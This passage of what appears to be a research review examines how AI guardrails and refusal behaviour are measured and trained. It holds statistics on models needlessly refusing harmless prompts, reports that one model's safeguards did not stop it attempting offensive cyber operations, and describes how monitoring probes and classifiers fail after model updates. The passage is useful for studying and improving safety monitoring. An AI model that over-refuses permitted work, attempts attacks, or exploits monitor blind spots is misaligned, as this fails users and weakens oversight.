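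Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, with a single classifier that reads both together. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations before testers began to attack them. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one over 226,000, or about 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand queries. Because the refusal rates were matched, the newer system didn't look stronger just by refusing more ordinary traffic. However, 2 weaknesses are too few for a precise estimate, and the two systems were guarding different models.

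The choice of rate matters, because one guard can be better at one false-alarm rate and worse at another. Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with a simple probe on Llama-3, averaging H over twelve kinds of attack prompt:

| | Area under the curve | H at a target FA of 5% | H at a target FA of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK has the larger area under the curve and catches more at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 1% the probe catches more than twice as much. The area averages over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and nobody would deploy a guard that refused half of all harmless prompts. It is better to show the whole curve, or at least the part with rates that a product could tolerate. Zhang, Xia and colleagues similarly report the result of their self-assessment system at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even 1% is high for a guardrail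 that blocks answers, though it may be fine for one that only marks conversations for review.

When a model refuses by itself, a tester has no threshold to set. The tester can still get several pairs of rates by running the model with different system prompts, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did, and compare models at the points where their false-alarm rates are closest. The comparison is approximate, since a system prompt can also change d' slightly.

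### Scores that can't be adjusted

Comparing guards at the same false-alarm rate requires scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. The probability the guard assigns to the word "harmful" can serve as its score, but 99.8% of these scores were practically 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning had already settled the verdict. When Na limited the guard to a false-alarm rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

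An invented example shows why the loss can be so large. Suppose 60 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 900 of 1,000 target prompts all score 1. Any threshold below 1 gives an FA of at least 6%, and any threshold above 1 refuses nothing. The only way to get an FA of 1% is to refuse a random sixth of the top-scoring prompts, which would lower H from 90% to 15%. A developer who found 6% too high would have to retrain or replace the guard.

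Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a graded score without reasoning first. Its scores are well calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, was 4.3%. Good calibration doesn't remove the trade-off between the two rates. At a threshold Na chose for stopping harmful answers early, the guard interrupted 95.0% of them, but also 28.5% of the benign ones.

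Calibration and discriminability are separate properties. If a developer halved all of a guard's scores, the ranking of the prompts and the ROC curve would stay the same. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the guard would refuse almost nothing.

Real guards show milder versions of this. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards by how well they ranked prompts or answers across all thresholds, and by their F1 at a threshold of 0.5. On one dataset of answers, ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 out of 100 for ranking and Llama Guard 4 scored 95.1, but their F1 scores were 26.2 and 87.6. Most of the F1 gap is presumably due to the threshold, because the two guards rank the answers almost equally well.

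The default threshold can also change which of two guards scores higher. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard 4B ranked the prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, scoring 90.5 against 84.5. But at the default threshold of 0.5, Qwen3Guard had the lower F1 (69.0 against 77.6). LLaDA-Guard is therefore the better choice at the default setting, though someone with enough labelled traffic to set a threshold might well prefer Qwen3Guard.

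These results also conflict with *TRACE*, in which the ShieldGemma series had far more false positives than misses. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, the three ShieldGemma models flagged only 2% to 10% of the harmless lookalikes, and two of them had very low F1 scores because they missed so much. Different prompts or a different threshold could explain the reversal, so it makes little sense to call a guard "strict" without specifying the prompts and threshold used.

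### Thresholds that slip on real prompts

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only if future prompts resemble the ones used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds of four detectors and a simple text-based check to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then tested these thresholds on real user prompts that were supposed to be harmless. On ToxicChat, the detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts, depending on the model it was applied to. On WildChat, the rate was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

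Each threshold was set using only 200 Dolly prompts, so some error was expected, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat did better. The more likely reason is that tidy, curated instructions like Dolly's get lower scores than the messier prompts people really type, so a threshold set on them is too low.

A threshold that is too low also inflates H. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold again, this time on ToxicChat, its false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts came close to 5%, but it also caught far fewer attacks:

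| Threshold set on | Llama-2: FA | Llama-2: H | Llama-3: FA | Llama-3: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 23.6% | 96.5% | 11.6% | 93.3% |
| ToxicChat | 5.4% | 57.0% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

A paper that measured FA on Dolly and H on the attack prompts could accurately report about 5% and 96.5% for Llama-2. Both figures come from the same threshold, but the detector would not achieve that combination on real traffic because the Dolly prompts are too easy.

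Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. A developer should therefore set the threshold on a sample of the product's own traffic where possible, and measure FA on a separate sample. Even a change of format can make a threshold unreliable. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) set a threshold for a guard that looks for copied text in emails written by AI agents. The guard raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new request templates, the same procedure gave 15 false alarms in 192 for one model and 69 in 192 for the other. A new base model can also shift the scores, even if the prompts stay the same.

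## How do training choices move the two rates?

Moving a guardrail's threshold improves one rate and worsens the other. Training can also change how well the guardrail separates target prompts from harmless ones, so it can improve both rates or worsen both. Most of the published experiments use open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The exact percentages may not hold for the largest commercial systems, but large effects probably go in the same direction.

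### Harmless examples in the training data

Harmless training examples can lower FA, and harmful ones can raise H. Harmless examples can also raise H, because developers often set the threshold on harmless prompts.

Suppose a developer accepts an FA of 1% and compares two versions of a guard on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 target prompts. The first version was trained on few harmless chemistry questions, so it gives some of them very high scores. The second version was trained on many such questions.

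| Harmless lookalikes in training | Threshold that gives an FA of 1% | Target prompts above it | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.9 | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Many | 0.6 | 850 of 1,000 | 85% |

The target prompts could have the same scores in both versions. The extra examples reduced the scores of harmless prompts, which let the developer lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 and catch another 350 target prompts. If the developer had left the threshold at 0.9, H would have stayed at 50% and FA would have dropped below 1%.

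Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of their Constitutional Classifiers in a similar way. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the prompt classifier and one for the answer classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most attack prompts within their limits on needless refusals. They also trained classifiers without the generated harmless examples. Both versions had the same pool of benign conversations, but adding the generated examples improved robustness by over 40%. They give the same explanation as above, that the classifiers got better at recognising the harmless prompts that limit how low the threshold can go.

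The generated examples covered harmless chemistry, other harmless topics, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as asking for help with a bank robbery. Requests in the last group are non-target prompts for a guard that blocks only chemical weapons, so training on them helps keep the guard within its policy. Removing any of the groups made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks answers. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the list of harmless topics and retraining.

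Adding more training data labelled harmless doesn't always help. Sharma and colleagues used a program to generate attack prompts and benign counterparts, but left its output out of the training data for their later classifiers because the benign examples were too similar to the content the guard was meant to block. If harmful prompts are mislabelled as harmless, the guard learns to let them through.

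### Prompts on both sides of the boundary

A policy may require a model to refuse only part of a topic. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda, manipulation and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. When they trained it only on refusals, its refusal rate on harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but its refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%. Nothing in the training data discouraged the model from refusing any prompt that looked slightly suspicious.

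To remedy this, the researchers added harmless prompts from just outside the boundary. A language model wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, with only one prompt in each pair violating the policy. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the other asks for a text condemning its conduct as malicious. The researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data, with answers from the model itself. They then tested on 1,539 new pairs, so H and FA each come from 1,539 prompts.

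| Model and training length | Harmless boundary prompts in training | H | FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4 passes through the data | No | 91.9% | 32.9% |
| | Yes | 87.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 passes, different mixture | No | 90.6% | 53.0% |
| | Yes | 87.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 12 passes | No | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% |

In the first comparison, the model made 443 fewer needless refusals and missed 64 more target prompts. A higher threshold would lower both rates, but it alone can't explain why needless refusals fell so much more. The rates give a d' of 1.84 without the boundary prompts and 2.89 with them. If d' had stayed at 1.84, cutting FA to 4.2% would have reduced H to about 54%. The criterion c also rose, from −0.48 to 0.29, so the model became better at telling the prompts apart and had a higher threshold for refusing.

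The improvement did not extend to the safe XSTest prompts. In the two longer runs, the boundary prompts barely changed the refusal rate on them, which stayed at 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and went from 18.0% to 19.2% for the DeepSeek model. That rate fell much further when López-Ávila and colleagues took general harmless prompts and replaced the answers, which came from an outside dataset, with Qwen3-8B's own, after checking that none was a refusal. It dropped from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, while the share of unsafe answers on broader tests rose modestly. A developer probably needs harmless examples of each kind of lookalike that users are likely to send.

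The drops in FA near the boundary are far larger than the differences López-Ávila and colleagues saw between training runs that differed only in random seed. The other changes are less certain, because H on the boundary prompts varied between seeds by up to 3 points and the XSTest rate by up to 8. Chance could therefore account for much of the 3-to-4-point falls in H and of the XSTest drop from 15.2% to 5.2%. All the results concern one topic, and similar programs generated the training and test pairs. WildGuard both filtered much of the training data and classified refusals in the test. The boundary is also debatable, since one of the target prompts asks for an argument that Pakistan's army should be disbanded, which many developers would allow.

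### Stock apologies and explanations

Training examples for harmful prompts usually contain a refusal, and its wording can affect FA. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits these refusals into an apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained four base models, which had no earlier instruction or safety training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. They used the same prompts each time but varied whether the refusals contained the apology, the explanation or both. In the table, H is the refusal rate on AdvBench and FA is the refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts.

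| Model | Apology and explanation | Apology only | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | H 98%, FA 61% | H 97%, FA 52% | H 98%, FA 29% |
| Mistral-7B | H 99%, FA 51% | H 95%, FA 44% | H 96%, FA 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | H 99%, FA 56% | H 99%, FA 50% | H 100%, FA 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | H 98%, FA 63% | H 99%, FA 69% | H 97%, FA 35% |

Removing the apology from the full refusals cut FA by 24 to 32 percentage points and changed H by at most 3. On a second set of harmful prompts, H fell by up to 6 points (from 100% to 94% for Mistral). Some of that drop may come from the judge, because H differed by at most 3 points when GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison.

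Kim and Kim argue that a stock apology is the same for every harmful prompt, so the model learns to connect it with surface features such as the word "kill". An explanation has to fit the request, which ties the refusal to the request's meaning. Explanations that named the requested action worked better than generic ones. For Llama, FA was 20% with specific explanations and 34% with generic ones, while H on AdvBench was 96% and 97%.

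To test the idea, they put the apology only in responses to prompts containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's refusal rate on harmless questions containing "shoot" rose from 12% to 28%. That rate hardly changed when the apology was attached to a different word. The evidence for other words is weaker. For "kill", the rate rose from 18% to 24%, which is only three more refusals in 50 questions. For "money", it rose from 40% to 64%, but it also reached 58% whenever the apology was attached to one of the other words.

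Much of the increase in needless refusals seems to come from using a fixed opening, which may not have to be an apology. Starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" raised Llama's FA from 29% to 56%, almost as high as with the apology. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of the usual one lowered FA from 61% to 45%. Length isn't the main cause, since explanations cut to one sentence, about as long as the apologies, still produced far fewer needless refusals.

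Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found almost no such effect in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They trained Llama-3-8B on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful prompts, with different kinds of responses to the harmful ones. Here both rates come from XSTest:

| Responses to harmful prompts in training | H | FA |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 76.0% | 9.2% |
| Replies from an existing chat model | 78.0% | 8.0% |
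| Explanations written for each request | 75.5% | 9.6% |

Between the first and last rows, the difference is one refusal on the 200 unsafe prompts and one on the 250 safe prompts.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used almost nine times as many ordinary examples as Kim and Kim, and harmful prompts made up 10% of their data rather than 20%. Their models also refused much less often. On AdvBench, the version trained on stock refusals refused only 60.6% of prompts, against 95% or more in Kim and Kim's study, so it had fewer needless refusals to eliminate. They also drew their stock refusals from a list, which varied the wording, and varied wording reduced FA in Kim and Kim's study. Neither group tested which of these differences matters. Wording seems likely to matter most when a model has little harmless training data.

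Wording did affect how well the refusals survived further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues then trained two versions on 7,473 maths problems with no safety content. H on AdvBench fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the version first trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one first trained on explanations. They didn't report FA after the maths training, so we can't tell whether the models became worse at recognising harmful requests or just less willing to refuse anything.

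### Copying, reasoning and preference pairs

Nguyen and colleagues compared three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In the second method, each example also contains written reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and the model learns to reproduce that reasoning before the answer. The third, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model so that the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely.

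These methods probably give different FAs. Reasoning before answering gives the model a chance to work out that a question about killing a computer process is harmless. Preference pairs encourage caution if the worse answers are mostly unsafe, but they should discourage over-refusal if the worse answers include needless refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues measured refusals on the 250 safe XSTest prompts. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

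| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.0% (3–9%) | 17.2% (13–22%) |
| Example answers | 59.6% (54–65%) | 62.4% (57–68%) |
| Example answers with reasoning | 42.8% (37–49%) | 24.0% (18–30%) |
| Preference pairs | 34.4% (29–40%) | 32.0% (27–38%) |

Training on example answers alone gave the highest FA on Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B. Adding reasoning lowered FA by 17 points on Llama, 38 on Qwen and 35 on Gemma, where almost no refusals remained. Preference pairs gave a lower FA than adding reasoning did on Llama, but a higher one on Gemma. The intervals for preference pairs and plain example answers overlapped on Gemma, so preference pairs may not have helped there at all.

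The comparison between ORPO, which trains on preference pairs, and the other two methods is also less well controlled. ORPO needs two answers for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 they used for the other two. ORPO's lower FA on Llama and Qwen could come partly from this difference in data.

Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals with a phrase list. Such lists tend to miss refusals worded as explanations, which could make the reasoning method look better than it is. A check with human labels would show how much of the 17-to-38-point drop is real. For harmful prompts, they counted unsafe answers rather than refusals, so there is no harmful-prompt refusal rate (H) to compare with these rates.

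### When a guard loses a label

Some guards give more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a "Controversial" level between safe and unsafe, and deployers can choose whether to block it. In *Where did Controversial go?*, a short undated note, the company Muvera reports training the smallest Qwen3Guard model further on data with a yes-or-no safety label. It made three versions, each by changing a different selection of the model's weights, and all three stopped using the middle level.

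This is one small case, and Muvera gives no prompt counts or rates. No independent test confirms the result. But the mechanism is simple. The new data never contained the middle label, so thousands of training steps rewarded the model for choosing one of the other two labels.

The version with the highest recall (H) was also the worst of the three, according to Muvera, because much of the gain came from extra false positives. This invented example shows how higher recall can hide the loss of a label. It has 100 target prompts and 250 harmless ones:

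| Guard | H | FA | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, "Controversial" allowed | 70 of 100 (70%) | 5 of 250 (2%) | 2.58 |
| Three levels, "Controversial" blocked | 90 of 100 (90%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 2.56 |
| Two levels, after further training | 85 of 100 (85%) | 20 of 250 (8%) | 2.44 |

The original guard labelled 20 target prompts and 20 harmless ones "Controversial". After the further training, it has to label each of them safe or unsafe, and in this example it labels 15 of each kind unsafe. It now separates target prompts from harmless ones slightly less well, and changing the setting for controversial content no longer has any effect. A developer who had been allowing "Controversial" prompts might still conclude that the guard had improved, because recall would rise from 70% to 85%.

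A developer can detect this by running the same prompts before and after training and counting how often each label appears. It wouldn't show up in recall alone, or in any other score that merges the middle level with a neighbouring level.

### Adjusting refusals after training

The methods described so far all require a new training run for each change. In 2024, Neel Jain and colleagues proposed refusal tokens, which let a developer train once and choose the refusal rate later. A refusal token is a marker that never appears in ordinary text. In the training data, every refusal begins with a marker that means "refuse", and every other answer can begin with one that means "respond". The trained model then produces a marker before anything else.

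A developer can set a threshold on the probability of the "refuse" marker, as with a guard's score. If the probability is 0.4 for some prompt, the model would normally choose "respond", but a threshold of 0.3 makes it refuse. A model can also have separate markers for different kinds of refusal, so that a developer can be strict about illegal requests and relaxed about questions the model may not know the answer to. The threshold also lets a tester plot H against FA at many settings for a model that refuses by itself.

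Changing this threshold, like any other, moves both rates in the same direction. It would also have little effect if almost all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as they were for the guard that reasons before its verdict. A refusal marker is also a fixed opening, and fixed openings raised FA in Kim and Kim's experiments. They didn't test markers of this kind, however, and adding a marker to ordinary answers as well might prevent the problem.

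Other methods adjust a trained model without markers. Kim and Kim tried two of them on their Llama models. SelfCD changes the probabilities of the next word as the model writes, and SCANS shifts the model's internal activations. H is again for AdvBench and FA for the safe XSTest prompts:

| Adjustment | Trained on apology and explanation | Trained on explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| None | H 98%, FA 61% | H 98%, FA 29% |
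| SelfCD | H 96%, FA 50% | H 96%, FA 20% |
| SCANS | H 98%, FA 48% | H 99%, FA 26% |

SelfCD lowered both rates in both models, much as a higher threshold would. For the model trained on apologies and explanations, d' stayed at about 1.8. SCANS raised it to about 2.1, but this estimate is rough because the rates were rounded to whole percentages. Removing the apology from the training data raised d' to about 2.6 without any adjustment after training. If a model refuses too much because of its training data, changing the data may work better than correcting the model afterwards. System prompts are even easier to change, but they mostly move the threshold.

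### The choices compared

The table gives the expected direction of each change, assuming the rest of the training stays the same.

| Training choice | H | FA | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmless lookalikes to a guard's training data | Up, if the developer resets the threshold to the same FA | Down, if the threshold stays put | Moderate: a large effect, but from one developer |
| Train only on refusals | Up | Up, sometimes sharply | Moderate: a very large effect on one model |
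| Add harmless prompts from just outside the boundary | Slightly down | Sharply down near the boundary, little change elsewhere | Moderate: two models, one topic |
| Replace stock apologies with explanations | Little change | Down or unchanged | Mixed: a large effect on four models in one study, none in another |
| Train further on unrelated data | Down | Unknown | Moderate: a large drop in one model, smaller after training on explanations |
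| Add reasoning to example answers | Not measured | Down | Moderate: three models, but the phrase list may miss refusals |
| Use preference pairs instead of example answers | Not measured | Down or unchanged | Weak: the training prompts also differed |
| Train a three-level guard on two-valued labels | Can go up | Can go up | Weak: one small, unconfirmed case |
| Train with refusal tokens, then change the threshold | Up or down, as chosen | Same direction as H | Strong for the direction, which follows from how a threshold works |

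## What happens when the base model changes or loses information?

Developers train a guard model from a base model, and a probe reads a base model's activations, so a change to the base model can change the guardrail's refusal rates even if nobody has changed the guardrail itself. This can happen when a developer releases a new version of the base model, compresses it to make it cheaper to run, or removes dangerous material from its training data.

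### Causes of a low hit rate

Suppose a guardrail had an H of 90% and an FA of 5%, and H fell to 50% after an update. The model may no longer recognise the target prompts, meaning here that nothing in its activations separates them from harmless ones. It may still recognise them, but its refusals no longer depend on whether it does. Or its threshold for refusing may have risen, so that it refuses only the prompts that look worst.

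The false-alarm rate (FA) helps show whether the threshold has risen. If only the threshold has moved, d' (how well refusals separate the two sets) stays at 2.9, and FA must have fallen to about 0.2%. If FA is still 5%, d' has dropped to 1.6, and the model has either stopped recognising target prompts or stopped acting on what it recognises. To distinguish those two causes, a tester has to look inside the model, for example by training a probe on its activations, because the refusal rates on the two sets aren't enough.

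A model may also answer a target prompt without knowing enough to help. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But in a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. A refusal judge would count every attempt as a miss, however far the model got.

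### Refusals before chat tuning

A base model can refuse harmful requests before its developer tunes it for chat. In 2024, researchers tested three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, these models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones.

Those averages give a d' of about 1.8 before chat tuning and 3.2 after it, while the criterion c fell from about 1.0 to 0.3. So tuning made the models better at telling the requests apart and more likely to refuse overall. The calculation is rough because it pools three different models.

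The base models may have picked up some of these refusals from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its training data predates ChatGPT. Some of its refusals were claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do the task. A phrase list counts these as refusals, although they may reflect the model's ability more than its caution.

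Base models start with very different refusal rates. Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused only 13% of harmful requests, but 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the Qwen base model refused almost three times as many harmless prompts as the Llama one.

A tester should compare a guard with its own base model, using the same prompts and the same refusal judge. Suppose one guard has an H of 90% and its base model had 60%, while another has 88% and its base model had 15%. The second developer's training raised H by 73 percentage points, compared with 30 for the first. Someone choosing a guard still needs the final rates, but these increases are the figures to use for choosing a training method.

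### When the scores move and the threshold doesn't

A probe's threshold may no longer be meaningful when the model behind the probe changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens. They trained a probe on one version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then applied both unchanged to a newer version. They did this 18 times, with 16 pairs of public models.

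The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases. It fell by at least half in one, and changed by less than that in the other seven. The two most extreme cases both involved Mistral models:

| Update | FA | H | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base version to chat version | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% → about 0.06% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

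AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores rank the prompts. It changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. A developer who checked only AUROC after the update would have concluded that the probe was fine.

The reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more prompts end up above the old threshold. In this invented example, harmless prompts average 0 and target prompts average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33:

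| Change in all scores | FA | H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 95% |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |

AUROC is about 0.98 in every row. The last row is close to the second Mistral update, where H halved. If FA was exactly 1% before that update, d' was about 3.0 before and 2.9 after, while c rose from 0.8 to 1.8. In effect, the probe became stricter about what it flagged but separated the prompts about as well as before.

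Real updates also change how widely the scores are spread. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the change in FA from just the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. In the second phase of the study, using both came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73.0% using the mean alone. For the 22 comparisons in which FA had clearly moved, the figure using both fell to 77%.

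To repair the threshold, the developer keeps the benign prompts that originally set it, runs them through the new model, and moves the threshold to the point where 1% of them score above it. This needs no new labels. In all nine cases where Shire and Kim report the result, FA returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold doesn't restore H to its earlier value. In the first Mistral update, H rose to 79.1% because the probe was flagging many more prompts, both harmful and harmless. At the corrected threshold, H was about 35%, slightly below the 39.6% from before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble the product's harmless traffic, because a threshold set on tidy instructions becomes less accurate on real user messages.

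Eight of the ten cases in which FA doubled came from the first phase, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the second phase, which mostly compared successive chat models and training stages, FA doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The two phases also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so these results don't establish that later updates are safer. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

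The kind of training also seems to matter. Shire and Kim briefly tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, FA at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. They suggest that safety training moves even benign prompts towards the side that the old probe classifies as harmful. This explanation fits the result, though they did only one training run per dataset. An update meant to make a model safer could therefore cause an old probe to give users many false alarms.

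Choosing a new threshold can't help if the scores no longer rank unsafe text above safe text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated drift by adding small disturbances to the numbers that a safety classifier takes as input. A disturbance equivalent to a rotation of about one degree cut AUROC from 85% to 50%, chance level, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. The released updates that Shire and Kim tested had no comparable effect, so simulated drift may be a poor guide to ordinary updates. The result is still a reason to check AUROC as well as FA.

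### Information that is present but not used

A model can carry the information needed for a judgement and still give answers that ignore it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this with questions about who wrote a text. Six open-weight models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Laubrock compared each model's answers with a probe on its activations, using d' for both:

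| Texts | Probes, median d' | Answers after post-training, d' |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 1.35 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The d' for the answers comes from how strongly the model preferred "AI" to "human" for each text, so it doesn't depend on the model's threshold. A negative value means the model preferred "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. Moving the threshold can't fix that, because it doesn't change how the texts are ranked.

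Post-training lowered the sensitivity (d') of the answers by 0.34 on average, but it improved answers in another task. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

These tasks show that post-training can change how a model uses information without erasing it. They don't involve harmful requests, though, and refusal may work differently. If the same thing happens in a guard, the developer may only need to train it to apply the information about weapons it already has, rather than add more.

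Labelled examples in the prompt can help. With 16 examples, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, while two examples hardly helped. The post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five direct comparisons, so the examples didn't remove the damage.

Laubrock added about 2,000 correct authorship judgements on news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on the newspaper and textbook sets, but on the chat messages they came out in the wrong order. A feature that suggests AI authorship in a newspaper can suggest human authorship in a chat. For the same reason, a guard developer who adds examples from one source should probably test on prompts from several others.

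A probe's success on the chat messages also doesn't show that the model had worked out who wrote them, because the words themselves contained that information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had a d' of 1.73, better than the typical probe. A forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, makes a related point about refusal. One kind of probe could detect refusals in Gemma-2, but when the feature it had found was removed, refusals rose by 3 percentage points. Removing a feature found by another kind of probe on the same model did suppress refusals.

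### What data filtering removes

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of dangerous biology knowledge, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks.

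Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

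Neither experiment measured refusals. Both groups tested what the models knew rather than whether they would answer, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions. A filtered model that tried to answer every weapons question would have an H of 0%, even if none of its answers were useful.

A recent commercial example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test dropped from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the new one is still much better at hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, it may still have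 much of what the base had already learned about attacks.

The hacking score can't be converted into a refusal rate, because a model can fail such a test either because it refuses or because it tries and fails. The 9.5-point drop shows that the model completes fewer attacks, but finding H would require counting the refusals separately.

Filtering may also weaken guards, because a model that has read little about a topic may be worse at recognising it. The most direct evidence is fairly old. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model worse at identifying such text as well as less likely to write it. One light filter, which removed only 0.9% of the data, lowered the model's overall score for identifying toxicity by 0.5 points and its score for generating it by 1.9. Filters that removed low-quality text made the model worse at identifying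 toxicity and also led it to produce more.

Developers were already aware of this trade-off. The survey *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) cites evidence that biased training data can help a model detect bias, and notes that the makers of Llama 2 chose not to filter out all unsafe content.

It is less clear whether the same holds for weapons. Wording makes a text toxic, so a toxicity filter removes exactly the examples a guard would need. A guard can recognise a question about a pathogen from vocabulary that also appears in textbooks and news reports. A careful filter would keep those texts, but a plain word list would remove them, and a guard trained from the resulting model might confuse dangerous questions with ordinary biology. That would lower H, raise FA or both. None of these studies trained a guard from a filtered model, so the direction of this effect is a guess and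 its size is unknown.

A model can lose the ability to produce harmful content without refusing less often. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed the weights that models rely on to produce such content. Models with safety training then refused more often, and models without it refused less. The refusal count includes cautionary remarks as well as outright refusals, and removing weights from a finished model is different from filtering its training data. Still, the result suggests that producing harmful content and refusing to produce it depend partly on different weights.

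A developer can also avoid the problem by training the guard from an unfiltered model and filtering only the guarded model. This doesn't work for a probe, which has to read the guarded model's activations. A guard that takes a written policy might also help. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a policy that explains the relevant terms might make up for some of what the filter removed, though they didn't test this.

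### What compression removes

Compression makes a model smaller or faster. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, while pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Both discard information, but they affect refusals differently.

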